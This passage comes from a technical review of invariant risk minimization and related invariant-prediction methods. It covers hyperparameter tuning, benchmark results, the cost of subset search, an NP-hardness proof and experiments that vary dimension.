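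The gain for IRMv1 is only 1.2 points, less than the standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs in the original experiment. Batch size has a more important effect on comparisons between methods. Risk extrapolation beats IRMv0 by 2 points when each step uses all the images, but the difference is 0.05 points with small batches. Some published rankings of IRM variants may therefore partly reflect an untuned batch size.

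### Choosing settings without seeing the test environment

Practitioners usually choose settings such as λ by accuracy on validation data, which are examples held back from training. If these examples come from the training environments, this method favours models with low error in those environments, which is also what ERM aims for. In Coloured MNIST, a rule that follows colour gets 85% of such examples right, while the best invariant predictor gets 75%. Choosing λ by accuracy will therefore give a value too small to stop the model from using colour.

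Holding back a whole environment seems a better way to choose λ, but environments are scarce. In their 2019 simulations, Arjovsky and colleagues used one of the three training environments for this purpose. Coloured MNIST has only two, so holding one back would leave a single environment, in which IRM returns the ERM solution. The held-back environment would not identify the right predictor either, because colour predicts the label correctly 80% or 90% of the time there, more often than shape does. It would favour shape only if colour and label disagreed more than 25% of the time.

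Tuning on the test environment defeats the purpose of the experiment, and Krueger and colleagues mark scores in their Coloured MNIST comparison that depend on it. Such tuning can also select the wrong model. In the usual test environment, a rule that predicts the opposite of what the colour suggests is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a rule based on shape. To exclude rules that reverse the colour, Krueger and colleagues required training accuracy to be higher than test accuracy when they counted how many random settings succeeded.

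*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* recommends testing in many environments for a similar reason. If the colour flip rates in the test environments are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the colour rule and its opposite both average 50% accuracy, while the shape rule stays at 75%.

Researchers can also tune settings on a different data set. Krueger and colleagues tuned on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, and used the same settings on PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Average accuracy on PACS was 70.91% for IRM, 70.60% for ERM and 71.07% for risk extrapolation. This approach doesn't require holding out any environments from the target data set, but it relies on the two problems needing similar settings.

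### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, released the DomainBed benchmark in 2020 to compare methods under the same tuning rules. It holds out each environment of a data set in turn and averages the results. They found that no method reliably outperformed ERM. Krueger and colleagues quote the scores for the four data sets that were cheapest to run, with settings chosen on validation data from the training environments:

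| Data set | ERM (%) | IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 78.1 ± 0.0 |
| PACS | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 84.4 ± 1.1 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 66.6 ± 1.0 |

IRM is slightly ahead on VLCS and slightly behind on the other three. Risk extrapolation was within a point of ERM on all four.

The Coloured MNIST scores are close to chance, apparently because they average one very low accuracy with two much higher ones. When the reversed environment is held out, a predictor that follows colour gets 10% right. When either of the others is held out, the training data includes the reversed environment, so colour is right only 45% or 50% of the time in training. ERM then uses shape instead, which can reach 75%. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53.3%, close to ERM's score. A predictor that always used shape would average 75%, so IRM's score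 of 51.8% suggests that the selected IRM models also followed colour when the reversed environment was held out.

The result shows that IRMv1 gave no benefit when tuned in the ordinary way. It does not show that IRMv1 is unable to solve the problem, because a selection rule that rewards the use of colour would be expected to produce this result. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* makes a related point in its closing dialogue. One speaker concludes from DomainBed that ERM is still the best choice if researchers select models carefully, and the other replies that in some problems ERM is at a disadvantage however they select the model.

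After DomainBed's 2020 comparison, *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) compared seven existing IRM variants on seven data sets, including PACS and VLCS, and added a new one, BLOC-IRM. This method builds on the game between environments but requires the environments' final predictors to agree, so training produces a single predictor instead of an average of several. The paper reports that BLOC-IRM beat the other variants in nearly all settings.

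Some researchers avoid IRMv1's optimisation problems by using a different penalty. Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built *RMBRec*, a shopping recommender that treats viewing, adding to a cart and buying as three environments. They use the variance penalty from risk extrapolation because they consider it more stable and efficient to optimise than IRMv1, but they cite earlier work for this claim and do not measure it themselves.

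### What one search costs

Krueger and colleagues' random search on Coloured MNIST shows how much computation tuning can take. For each level of imbalance in the data, they drew 340 combinations of six settings:

- the penalty weight, from 100 to 1,000,000;
- the step at which the penalty rises, from 50 to 250;
- the learning rate, from about 0.00005 to 0.0016;
- the weight decay, from 0.0001 to 0.01;
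- the number of hidden units, from 128 to 4,096;
- the number of training steps, from 201 to 601.

At an average of 401 steps, this comes to 340 × 401 = 136,340 steps, or about 270 times as many as the 501 steps of the original run. If every step uses all 50,000 images, the network processes about 6.8 billion images.

The search on VLCS combined six penalty weights, two learning rates and two batch sizes, for a total of 24 settings. Running each setting ten times for each of the four held-out collections meant training 24 × 4 × 10 = 960 networks. ERM has no penalty weight, so the same search needs only 160.

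The selection rule can multiply the computation again. Suppose a benchmark tries 20 settings with three random seeds and holds out each of four environments in turn. If the validation data come from the training environments, this requires training 20 × 3 × 4 = 240 networks, or 1.2 million updates at 5,000 steps each. If each of the three remaining environments must also take a turn as the validation environment, the number rises to 720, not counting any final training on all three.

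### Does tuning cost more with more covariates?

Arjovsky, Krueger, Rosenfeld and their colleagues all tuned IRM on problems with a fixed number of covariates. Their results are evidence that IRM is sensitive to its settings, but they do not measure whether the sensitivity increases with d. IRMv1 adds two settings, the penalty weight and the time at which it rises, and this number stays the same as d grows. The trap at zero also appears with a single covariate, so high dimension is not its cause. The claim that tuning gets harder as d grows is therefore an inference, and the following calculations show what it depends on.

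The first concerns speed. Let the harvest be the sum of c independent causes, as in the earlier extension of the farm example, with no spurious covariates. Near the correct coefficients, the training error has a second derivative of 60 in every direction. The penalty adds 4,000λc in the direction that changes all the coefficients equally and nothing in the others. The learning rate therefore has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/c, which slows progress in the other directions, where the gradient comes only from the training error. With λ = 100 and a learning rate of 1 divided by the largest second derivative, reducing the distance to the correct coefficients tenfold takes about 150,000 steps for 10 causes and 1.5 million for 100. ERM can solve the same problem in one step for any c. These figures are for plain gradient descent, and methods that use second derivatives would need far fewer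 steps.

Extra spurious covariates can also narrow the range of suitable penalty weights. In the farm example with a million samples per environment, sampling error in the penalty would make the zero predictor score better on average than the correct rule if λ were above 15,000. The lower limit depends on how much spurious weight is acceptable. To keep the total weight on the barn records at or below 0.25, λ must be at least about 800 with one record and 13,000 with four. With five records it must exceed 20,000, so no value meets both conditions. In a search that draws λ evenly on a logarithmic scale between 100 and 1,000,000, about one draw in three is suitable with one record and about one in 70 with four. More data would widen the range again.

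*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* replaces λ with a tolerance ε for the penalty, but a similar difficulty remains. Its guarantee of recovering exactly the set of predictors within the tolerance requires a number of samples proportional to 1/κ², where κ is the distance between ε and the nearest penalty of any candidate predictor. More covariates usually mean more candidates, and one of them may have a penalty very close to ε. That many samples are sufficient for the guarantee, but a real search may need fewer.

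Finally, more spurious dimensions may require more environments, and some searches train a model for each one. In the linear classification model, fitting needs k + 1 environments. A user who holds back each training environment in turn therefore needs k + 2, and a benchmark that also holds out each environment as a test needs k + 3. With 20 settings and three seeds, the numbers of networks are:

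| Spurious dimensions k | One application: 60(k + 2) | Full benchmark: 60(k + 3)(k + 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 720 |
| 10 | 720 | 9,360 |
| 100 | 6,120 | 630,360 |

For polynomial models of degree p, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* requires a number of environments that grows like dᵖ, where d is the number of covariates. At degree 2, doubling the number of covariates would quadruple the number of environments. A search that holds out each environment in turn would then have to train four times as many networks. Using a single fixed validation environment would avoid this increase, but the chosen settings would then depend on how that environment happened to differ from the rest.

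The growth in the table depends on k, not d, so adding pixels to the coloured image would not cause it. If the extra pixels only repeated the same colour, they would not shrink the range of suitable penalty weights either. The barn records narrow that range only because their separate errors average out, whereas exact duplicates add no accuracy. Duplicates would still require a lower learning rate in plain gradient descent, but this also happens with ERM.

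## The computational cost of selecting invariant covariates

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the earlier method that IRM was meant to improve on, tests subsets of the measured covariates one at a time. It has no penalty weight to tune and no objective on which training can get stuck, but the number of subsets doubles with every added covariate.

### Testing every subset

Peters and colleagues give two versions of ICP for linear models. The faster one works as follows:

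1. Choose a subset of the covariates, starting with the empty one, and regress the outcome on it using the pooled data.
2. Compare the prediction errors in each environment with those in the others. Reject the subset if the means or variances differ significantly.
3. Repeat this for every subset.
4. Return the covariates that belong to all the accepted subsets.

Suppose that in the farm example rainfall has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, while the noise in the harvest and in the barn has variance 1 in both. With enough data, the four subsets give these results:

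| Subset | Coefficients in the two environments | Error variances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 and 5 | rejected |
| Rainfall | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | accepted |
| Barn | 0.67 and 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | rejected |
| Rainfall and barn | (0.5, 0.5) in both | 0.5 and 0.5 | accepted |

Rainfall is the only covariate in both accepted subsets, so ICP returns rainfall. IRM would choose the rule that uses both covariates, which also has zero penalty and fits the training data better.

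ICP guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every covariate it returns is a true cause, where α is the significance level of each test, often 0.05. The set of true causes passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. ICP returns only the covariates shared by all the subsets that pass, so whenever the set of true causes passes, every returned covariate belongs to it. ICP can therefore test a million subsets without making the individual tests stricter. The guarantee requires the noise in the outcome to have the same distribution in every environment and to be independent of the causes.

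In simulations across 100 settings, Peters and colleagues found that ICP kept its rate of false selections at or below 5%, while every other method's rate reached 40% or more in some settings. ICP was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 settings, and LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise, was best in 54.

The drawback of this reliability is that ICP often returns few covariates or none. If the environments differ only in how strongly the barn responds to the harvest, the harvest has the same distribution in all of them. The empty subset then passes the test, and ICP returns no covariates, however many such environments there are. IRM can recover rainfall from three of them. Given unlimited data, ICP is certain to find all the causes if each covariate has an environment in which only that covariate changes. This takes d + 1 environments, including an undisturbed one. Two are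 enough if the second multiplies the noise in each covariate by a separate random factor.

### Two to the power d

The table shows how many subsets ICP has to consider, and how long this would take at a million tests per second.

| Covariates d | All subsets | Time | Subsets of at most three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds | 176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 second | 1,351 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years | 20,876 |

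The search can stop early when the answer is empty, either because the empty subset passes or because two accepted subsets have no covariate in common. If the answer is not empty, ICP has to test every subset.

Peters and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. One is to assume that there are at most a few causes, which gives the last column of the table. The other is to select promising covariates with an ordinary regression method and run ICP only on those. If the selection keeps all the causes with probability at least 1 − α, the overall guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2α, instead of 1 − α.

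ICP tested all 8,192 subsets of the covariates in a study of 4,739 American school pupils and accepted 1,565 subsets. The outcome was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. The two environments were pupils who lived nearer to a four-year college than the median distance of 10 miles and those who lived farther away. Only test scores and having a father without a college degree had a significant effect.

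With 6,170 yeast genes, ICP needed both shortcuts. There are about 39 billion subsets of at most three genes, so the researchers first picked ten candidate causes for each target gene and then tested the 176 subsets of up to three. ICP reported eight cause-effect pairs that could be checked against experiments in which biologists had deleted the supposed cause. Six of the eight were correct. Random guessing is right 9.2% of the time, and no rival method got more than two out of eight. The shortcuts can work well, but ICP cannot find a cause that is not among the ten candidates.

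### Few samples, many subsets

ICP's caution comes partly from its intersection step. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (EILLS) instead looks for the subset that predicts best among those whose regression coefficients are the same in every environment. It minimises

Σₑ E[(Y − vᵀX)²] + γ Σⱼ 1{vⱼ ≠ 0} Σₑ (E[(Y − vᵀX)Xⱼ])²

where v holds the coefficients, γ is a penalty weight, and 1{vⱼ ≠ 0} is 1 if the predictor uses covariate j and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is the squared average product of the prediction error with each covariate in use.

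IRMv1 leaves some weight on the barn at any finite λ, but EILLS applies a covariate's whole penalty term even when its coefficient is tiny. The correct coefficients therefore minimise the EILLS objective exactly once γ exceeds a finite threshold, provided that every subset containing a spurious covariate has coefficients that change between environments. The threshold is higher when those coefficients change less. If cows stand on grass 60% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, a moderate γ is enough. At 89% and 90%, γ has to be much larger, and the method needs more data.

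Two environments can be enough, and the number of samples needed is modest. When the environments differ enough and are not too numerous, the error in the coefficients shrinks like √(d/(nm)), the best possible rate for ordinary regression. If the number of causes is fixed and the method also penalises the number of covariates used, the number of samples needed to select exactly the right covariates grows only with the logarithm of d. Going from a thousand covariates to a million would roughly double that number.

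The on-off terms make the minimum exact but hard to find. For a fixed subset, the objective is quadratic and can be minimised by solving one linear system, but d covariates give 2ᵈ subsets to compare. The main simulation had 12 covariates, three of them causes and three spurious, and therefore 4,096 subsets. With 200 samples from each of two environments, the squared error in the coefficients was about 0.1 for EILLS and about 4 for pooled least squares. ICP still missed causes at 1,000 samples. IRM's solutions were only slightly better than pooled least squares, even with the penalty weight that brought them closest to the true coefficients.

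In 2024, Gu, Fang, Bühlmann and Fan extended the idea to neural networks with FAIR. One network predicts the outcome from a selected subset of covariates. In each environment, a second network is trained to find a function of the same covariates that correlates with the prediction errors. No such function exists if the predictions equal the average outcome given those covariates, so training penalises the first network for any correlation the second finds. To select covariates, FAIR replaces on-off choices with random switches whose probabilities gradient descent can adjust. EILLS can use the same switches, and its creators tested this version with 70 covariates. But the guarantees for both methods apply only to the lowest point of the objective, and there is no proof that gradient descent reaches it.

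### No fast method for every case

For years it was unclear whether any method could work with neither many samples nor a long search. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proved that no such method works in general unless P = NP.

The theorem is about deciding whether regressing the outcome on some subset of the covariates gives the same coefficients, not all zero, in two environments. The covariances among the covariates and the outcome are known exactly in each environment, so there is no sampling error, and the subset does not have to be identified.

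This question is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, but no one has proved it.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a regression problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. The three variables in a clause have eight possible combinations of values, seven of which make the clause true. For a formula with q clauses, Gu and colleagues create one covariate for each of the 7q combinations that make a clause true, plus one extra, so d = 7q + 1.

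In the first environment, the covariates are uncorrelated with one another, and each has variance 1 and covariance 1 with the outcome. A regression on any subset then gives every covariate in it a coefficient of 1. An invariant subset must therefore have coefficients of 1 in the second environment too.

The second environment encodes the formula:

- Every covariate has variance 5d.
- Two combinations have covariance 1 if they conflict, meaning that they belong to the same clause or give one variable different values. Otherwise their covariance is 0.
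- The extra covariate has covariance 1/2 with every combination.
- The covariance with the outcome is 5d + 1/2 for each combination and 5d + q/2 for the extra covariate.

Coefficients of 1 solve the normal equations for a subset only if both of these conditions hold. For each selected combination,

5d + (number of selected combinations it conflicts with) + (1/2 if the extra covariate is selected) = 5d + 1/2

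and for the extra covariate, if it is selected,

5d + (number of selected combinations)/2 = 5d + q/2.

The number of conflicts is a whole number, so the first equation can hold only if the subset includes the extra covariate and has no conflicts. The second equation then requires the subset to contain exactly q combinations. Since two combinations from the same clause always conflict, the subset must contain one from each clause. Together, these combinations give every variable a consistent value and make the formula true. Conversely, any solution of the formula gives an invariant subset.

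For the single clause "A or B or C", the reduction produces eight covariates and seven invariant pairs, one for each way to make the clause true. The number of nontrivial invariant subsets always equals the number of solutions, so formulas with at most one solution become regression problems with at most one such subset. These problems are also hard, so the difficulty does not come only from choosing among many invariant subsets. The proof for this case uses a randomised reduction, so a fast algorithm would solve every problem in NP with high probability rather than with certainty.

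The problem is still NP-hard if the error variance must match across environments, as in ICP, or if each covariate is correlated with only a few others.

### What the theorem implies for estimation and for IRM

Finding an approximate answer can be as hard as finding an exact one. The correct coefficients in the construction are all 0 or 1, so rounding an estimate that is off by less than 1/2 in each coefficient recovers the exact subset. Therefore, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a relative squared error below 1/(20d). This error is the squared difference between the estimated predictions and those of the nearest invariant predictor, divided by the outcome's total mean square over the two environments.

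At d = 100 that limit is 0.05%, which would hardly matter in practice. But a more elaborate construction raises it to the order of d^(−ε) for any fixed ε above zero, so the guaranteed error cannot shrink like any fixed power of 1/d. More data does not help, because the covariances are already exact. Gu and colleagues leave open whether a level of accuracy that does not depend on d is also unattainable.

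The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that some covariance matrices encode hard problems, but not how often this happens in real data. With 20 covariates, an exhaustive search still takes only about a second by the estimate above.

The theorem also covers only selection among measured covariates, whereas IRM searches over continuous representations, which may mix all the covariates. IRMv1 avoids searching over subsets by imposing a weaker requirement, with one condition per environment. Even among linear predictors, many that satisfy these conditions correspond to no invariant subset, so solving IRMv1 would not generally answer the question in the theorem. The theorem therefore does not prove that IRMv1 is NP-hard.

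### Limiting the size of the subsets

Gu and colleagues also propose a cheaper method, invariance-guided regularisation. It examines only subsets of at most L covariates, where L sets the computing budget, and then minimises

½ · (average squared error over the environments) + γ Σⱼ wⱼ|vⱼ|

The weight wⱼ measures how unstable covariate j is. To compute it, the method takes every subset of at most L covariates that includes j, measures how much the regression's predictions differ between environments for each subset, and keeps the smallest value. A covariate that belongs to an invariant subset of at most L covariates therefore has a weight of zero and is not penalised. Once the weights are known, the objective is convex and standard software can minimise it.

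In one of their examples, the covariates are one cause and two effects of the outcome. With L = 1, the regression coefficient on the cause alone is 1 in both environments. The coefficient on the first effect alone falls from 1.33 to 1, and that on the second alone falls from 1.33 to 0.5. Their equations therefore give the three covariates weights of 0, 1/6 and 5/12. As γ rises from zero, the solution moves smoothly from pooled least squares to the causal predictor at γ = 3.5. Intermediate values of γ keep some of the effects' predictive power, which is useful if the effects' relationship to the outcome weakens in a new environment but does not reverse.

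The method recovers the causal predictor only if every cause belongs to an invariant subset of at most L covariates. This holds with L = 1 if the causes are uncorrelated in every environment, but it can fail if they are correlated. Suppose the outcome is X₁ + X₂ plus noise, both causes have variance 1, and their correlation is 0 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. Regressing the outcome on X₁ alone then gives a coefficient of 1 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second, so with L = 1 the method penalises a true cause. L = 2 solves the problem here, but ten causes that are all correlated might require L = 10. The number of subsets grows roughly like d to the power L, so the amount of computation becomes exponential again if L has to grow with d.

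Gu and colleagues tested the method with L = 2 by predicting the daily returns of two property companies. They used 199 covariates: the previous day's returns of 100 large American companies and the same day's returns of the other 99. Setting L = 2 reduces the number of subsets to consider from about 8 × 10⁵⁹ to 19,900. They trained on two periods of 100 days, chose γ on a third period, and tested on four later ones. The table gives the worst R² over the four test periods, averaged over 100 runs. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always predicting zero.

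| Method | American Tower | Simon Property |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance-guided regularisation | 0.131 | 0.048 |
| PCMCI+ (causal discovery for time series) | 0.051 | −0.057 |
| Causal Dantzig | −0.150 | −0.006 |
| Anchor regression or lasso | −0.199 | −0.018 |
| DRIG | −0.553 | −0.201 |

The new method was the only one with a positive score for both companies, although it explained little of the variation. In a second test, it was trained on data from 1950 and 2000, with 420 covariates, and predicted four climate measurements in 2020. Its average error was 2.5% to 3.4% lower than the best competing method's, a gap smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Neither experiment included IRM or ICP, so neither shows how the method compares with them.

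### Other ways round the search

Stronger assumptions about how environments differ can remove the search completely. Causal Dantzig, anchor regression and DRIG assume that the equations linking the variables are linear and never change, and that environments only add disturbances to the covariates. The average product of each covariate with the noise in the outcome is then the same in both environments. For Causal Dantzig, this gives one linear equation per covariate:

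(difference in the covariates' covariance matrices) · v = (difference in their covariances with the outcome)

In the farm example, suppose the variance of rainfall rises from 1 to 4 and the variance of the barn's noise rises from 1 to 2. The equations are 3a + 3b = 3 and 3a + 4b = 3, where a is the coefficient on rainfall and b is the coefficient on the barn. The solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which is the causal rule. A thousand covariates would give a thousand such equations, which a computer can solve easily.

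But if the barn's noise stays the same and its response to the harvest doubles instead, one of the equations linking the variables has changed, and the same calculation gives a = −0.4 and b = 0.6. The user has to know in advance which kind of change occurred, but IRM and ICP were both designed to work without that knowledge.

Another approach is to give up the guarantee and search heuristically. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model on promising subsets from standard selection methods, so that it generates similar ones. The method then steers the model towards subsets whose loss has a low mean and variance across environments, using scores based on ICP as additional guidance. The variables that switch covariates on and off are continuous during the search, so the method can follow gradients instead of listing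 subsets.

Malarkkan and colleagues report that their method predicts better out of distribution than methods based on sparsity, decision trees or repeated selection. Its variance term has the same weakness as risk extrapolation when some environments are noisier than others. The NP-hardness result also still applies, because the sampling isn't guaranteed to find an invariant subset when one exists.

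### IRM in place of subset search

Using IRM instead of testing subsets can reduce computation. *Finding Valid Adjustments under Non-ignorability with Minimal DAG Knowledge* (Shah, Shanmugam and Ahuja, 2021) uses IRM to estimate the effect of a treatment from data without a randomised trial. The estimate is biased if, for example, sicker patients are more likely to receive the treatment. Researchers correct for this by comparing patients who are alike on certain covariates, called a valid adjustment set, but they have to know which covariates to use.

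The method requires an expert to identify one measured covariate that directly influences who gets the treatment. Suppose this covariate is distance to the clinic, and it has no other link to recovery. Patients who travel a long way for the drug are probably sicker than treated patients who live nearby. Among treated patients, recovery will therefore vary with distance unless the comparison accounts for how sick they were. Shah and colleagues use the known covariate to divide the data into artificial environments. They prove that, when all the covariates precede the treatment, a subset without the known covariate meets a standard criterion for valid adjustment exactly when the outcome is independent of the environment given that subset and the treatment.

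Their first algorithm tests every subset for this independence, which limits it to small numbers of covariates. The second uses IRMv1 instead, replacing up to 2ᵈ tests with a single continuous optimisation. They report that this version scales well as covariates are added.

They prove the equivalence for the independence test, which IRMv1 only approximates, so a predictor with a small penalty may still rely on an invalid set. Creating more artificial environments may not help much, because their differences all come from the same known covariate.

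## Experiments that vary dimension, and results on real data

In theory, extra spurious dimensions should cause trouble for IRM mainly when they vary separately between environments and there are too few environments. Most experiments cannot test this because their easy and hard problems differ in several ways at once. Aubin and colleagues, who include three of IRM's four inventors, came closest to a direct test by using linear models and changing one number at a time.

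### Three small linear problems

Each problem has five invariant and five spurious covariates by default, with three training environments of 10,000 samples each.

- **Example 1** is a regression like the farm example. Five causes produce five hidden quantities. The outcome is proportional to the sum of these quantities, which also produce five effects. Only the size of the causes and of the noise in the hidden quantities changes between environments, and one number controls both.
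- **Example 2** imitates the cows and camels. Five covariates identify the animal almost perfectly, but their values are about a hundred times smaller than those of the five background covariates. The background matches the animal 95%, 97% or 99% of the time, depending on the environment.
- **Example 3** is a classification problem close to the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The invariant covariates differ slightly between the two classes, by the same amount in every environment. The spurious ones usually differ much more, but in a direction drawn at random for each environment.

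Each problem also has a version in which a fixed random rotation mixes all ten covariates, so that none is purely invariant or purely spurious.

The test data come from the same environments, but the spurious covariates are shuffled among the examples, so these covariates are useless for prediction. An "oracle", ERM trained on data shuffled in the same way, shows what error is achievable. For each method, Aubin and colleagues tried 20 random settings and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data from the training environments. They repeated the whole process 50 times with new data. The table gives the errors averaged over the three environments.

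| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (squared error) | 13.36 | 11.15 | 10.42 |
| Example 1, rotated | 13.33 | 11.06 | 10.45 |
| Example 2 (% wrong) | 42 | 45 | 0 |
| Example 2, rotated | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Example 3 (% wrong) | 48 | 49 | 0 |
| Example 3, rotated | 48 | 49 | 0 |

Most of the error in Example 1 is noise that no method can remove. IRMv1 removes about three quarters of the avoidable part of ERM's error. The difference is clearest in the least noisy environment, where the errors are 1.62 for ERM, 0.20 for IRMv1 and 0.05 for the oracle.

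IRMv1 fails completely on the other two problems, even though they have only ten covariates. In Example 2, a predictor that used only the background would get 43%, 50% and 42% of the test examples wrong in the three environments. IRMv1's error rates match these to the nearest per cent, so it almost certainly learned to use only the background.

Aubin and colleagues give two reasons why Example 2 is hard. The first is that the animal covariates are so small that a predictor needs very large coefficients to use them, and gradient descent is slow to reach such coefficients. The second is that adding covariates makes it easier to fit the training data perfectly with the background alone. The second reason cannot explain the failure at the default size. The background is wrong for about 900 of the 30,000 training examples, and the five background covariates cannot identify those 900 because they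 carry no information about the animal beyond whether it stands on grass or sand. The difference in scale is therefore the more likely cause, and it does not depend on the number of covariates. Rescaling each covariate to the same variance would remove this difference in the original version, but not in the rotated one.

Choosing settings on validation data from the training environments may also have hurt IRMv1, as in the DomainBed comparison.

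### More environments, more spurious dimensions

Aubin and colleagues then varied the number of environments from 2 to 10, keeping five invariant and five spurious covariates. On Example 3, IRMv1 came close to the oracle at about six environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. The linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues gives the same threshold, and their simulation showed the same pattern. IRMv1 can therefore work even when its settings are chosen on the training environments, as they still were here.

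Adding environments did not make IRMv1 succeed on Example 2, and ERM did better. This fits the explanation based on scale, because new environments do not make the animal covariates any larger.

The second sweep varied the number of spurious covariates, with three environments and five invariant covariates throughout. As spurious covariates were added, IRMv1 got worse on Example 3 but not on Example 1. On Example 2, its error rose until there were as many spurious covariates as invariant ones.

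The number of covariates d and the number of spurious dimensions k rise together in this sweep, so the results from any single problem can't separate their effects. Examples 1 and 3 gained the same number of covariates, but results worsened only in Example 3. The calculation for the farm example suggests that this is because a single number controls how all the effects change in Example 1, while each spurious covariate changes separately in Example 3. With three environments, the theorem allows only two spurious dimensions that change separately.

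On the rotated versions, IRMv1 has an advantage over methods that treat covariates one at a time. ANDMask, for example, updates a coefficient only if the change would be in the same direction in most environments. Its test error rose from 34% on Example 3 to 47% on the rotated version. The rotation did not affect IRMv1 in either sweep.

Neither sweep added irrelevant covariates while holding k fixed, and neither made d large compared with the number of samples. The experiments therefore support the claim about spurious dimensions and environments but do not test the claim about covariates and samples.

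### From twelve features to images

*Learning Causal Models Online* (Javed, White and Bengio, 2020) reduces Coloured MNIST to a feature-selection problem. Ten binary features give the digit and two give the colour, so a linear model has 12 covariates and one spurious dimension. Colour and digit predict the label as reliably as in the original dataset, so the best invariant predictor is right 75% of the time.

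IRM reached 75.0% in both training and test, and tuning was much easier than in the experiments on images. Javed and colleagues tried 36 combinations of three learning rates, three strengths of an extra sparsity penalty and four IRM penalty weights between 1,000 and 1,000,000, and only eight failed. Each IRM weight appeared in nine combinations, so every weight worked with at least one choice of the other settings.

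IRM needed to be told which environment each example came from. Without this information, it scored 85.0% in training and 10.0% in testing, the same as a rule that follows colour. Storing up to 500,000 past examples and sampling from them at random did not help. Javed and colleagues designed a method for this situation that processes examples in the order they arrive and removes features whose coefficients keep changing. It also reached 75.0%.

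They then replaced the 12 features with 14 by 14 pixel images and used a small neural network. To make the problem easier, they widened the difference between the training environments, so that colour predicted the correct label 76% of the time in one and 99% in the other. But the best of 50 IRM configurations reached only 63.9% test accuracy. Colour was still the only spurious dimension, so the drop of 11 points cannot come from a lack of environments. The network now had to learn to recognise digits as well as ignore colour, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two tasks. Javed and colleagues suspect that careful tuning would have improved IRM's result.

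### Coloured digits with more classes

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, came closer to varying dimension on images. They divided the digits into 2, 5 or 10 classes and gave each class its own colour and input channel. The images had 14 by 14 pixels, so the number of inputs rose from 392 with 2 classes to 1,960 with 10. A quarter of the labels were wrong, as in Arjovsky and colleagues' original experiment.

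| Classes | Inputs | ERM, test (%) | IRMv1, test (%) | Greyscale network, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 392 | 19.6 | 67.6 | 71.6 |
| 5 | 980 | 41.0 | 62.0 | 71.7 |
| 10 | 1,960 | 39.2 | 58.6 | 71.9 |

The greyscale network, trained without colour, did equally well with any number of classes, so recognising the digits did not become harder. IRMv1 fell from 4 points behind the greyscale network to 13 points behind. With five and ten classes, IRMv1's training accuracy was 82% and 83%, so it must have used colour, memorised wrong labels, or both.

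More environments should not have been necessary. A colour with ten possible values amounts to nine spurious dimensions, but the environments still differ only in the probability that the colour is wrong. As the number of classes increased, the first layer of the network also grew from about 100,000 weights to about 500,000, while the number of training images stayed at 50,000. IRMv1 also had one multiplier per class instead of one in total. Choe and colleagues suspect that adding up the squared gradients of more multipliers makes the penalty less effective. IRMv1 got worse as several kinds of dimension increased together, so the experiment does not show which of them is responsible.

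A separate experiment used two classes and divided the same 50,000 images into more environments. Two environments were already enough to rule out colour, and test accuracy fell from 70.1% with two to 68.4% with ten. Choe and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because neighbouring environments became more alike. With ten environments, each also had only 5,000 images instead of 25,000, which could have the same effect.

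### How different the environments are, and how noisy

Choe and colleagues also varied other factors, some of which mattered more than the number of classes. When both training environments had the same colour error rate of 20%, IRMv1 relied on colour and scored below chance. It scored above chance once the two rates differed by at least 5 percentage points, and approached the greyscale network's score when they differed widely.

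They also let the reliability of shape differ between the environments, so that shape was only approximately invariant. A difference of 5 points did no harm. At 10 points, the same difference as for colour, IRMv1's accuracy was close to 50%. With larger differences it fell towards ERM's level. IRMv1 favoured whichever clue was more stable, even if neither was perfectly so. This is encouraging for real data, where exact invariance is unlikely, but only if the useful relationship varies less than the spurious ones.

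IRMv1 had no advantage when the useful relationship was already strong. With no wrong labels, ERM reached 92.7% test accuracy and IRMv1 reached 91.0%, even though IRMv1 trained for 20 times the usual number of steps. The greyscale network reached 97.9%, so both methods still lost accuracy because of colour.

In their last experiment, Choe and colleagues used film reviews instead of digits. They added a full stop or an exclamation mark to each sentence as a false clue to whether it was positive or negative, and gave the model the average of 300-dimensional word vectors. When the link between punctuation and sentiment was reversed, IRMv1 scored 61.4% and ERM 30.4%. A model trained without the false clue scored 61.5%, which is low partly because a quarter of the labels were wrong. Choe and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on the test sets, including the reversed one, and each of the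 three test sets had only about 290 sentences. The result shows that IRMv1 can work on text when someone already knows which settings to use.

### From invented biases to natural ones

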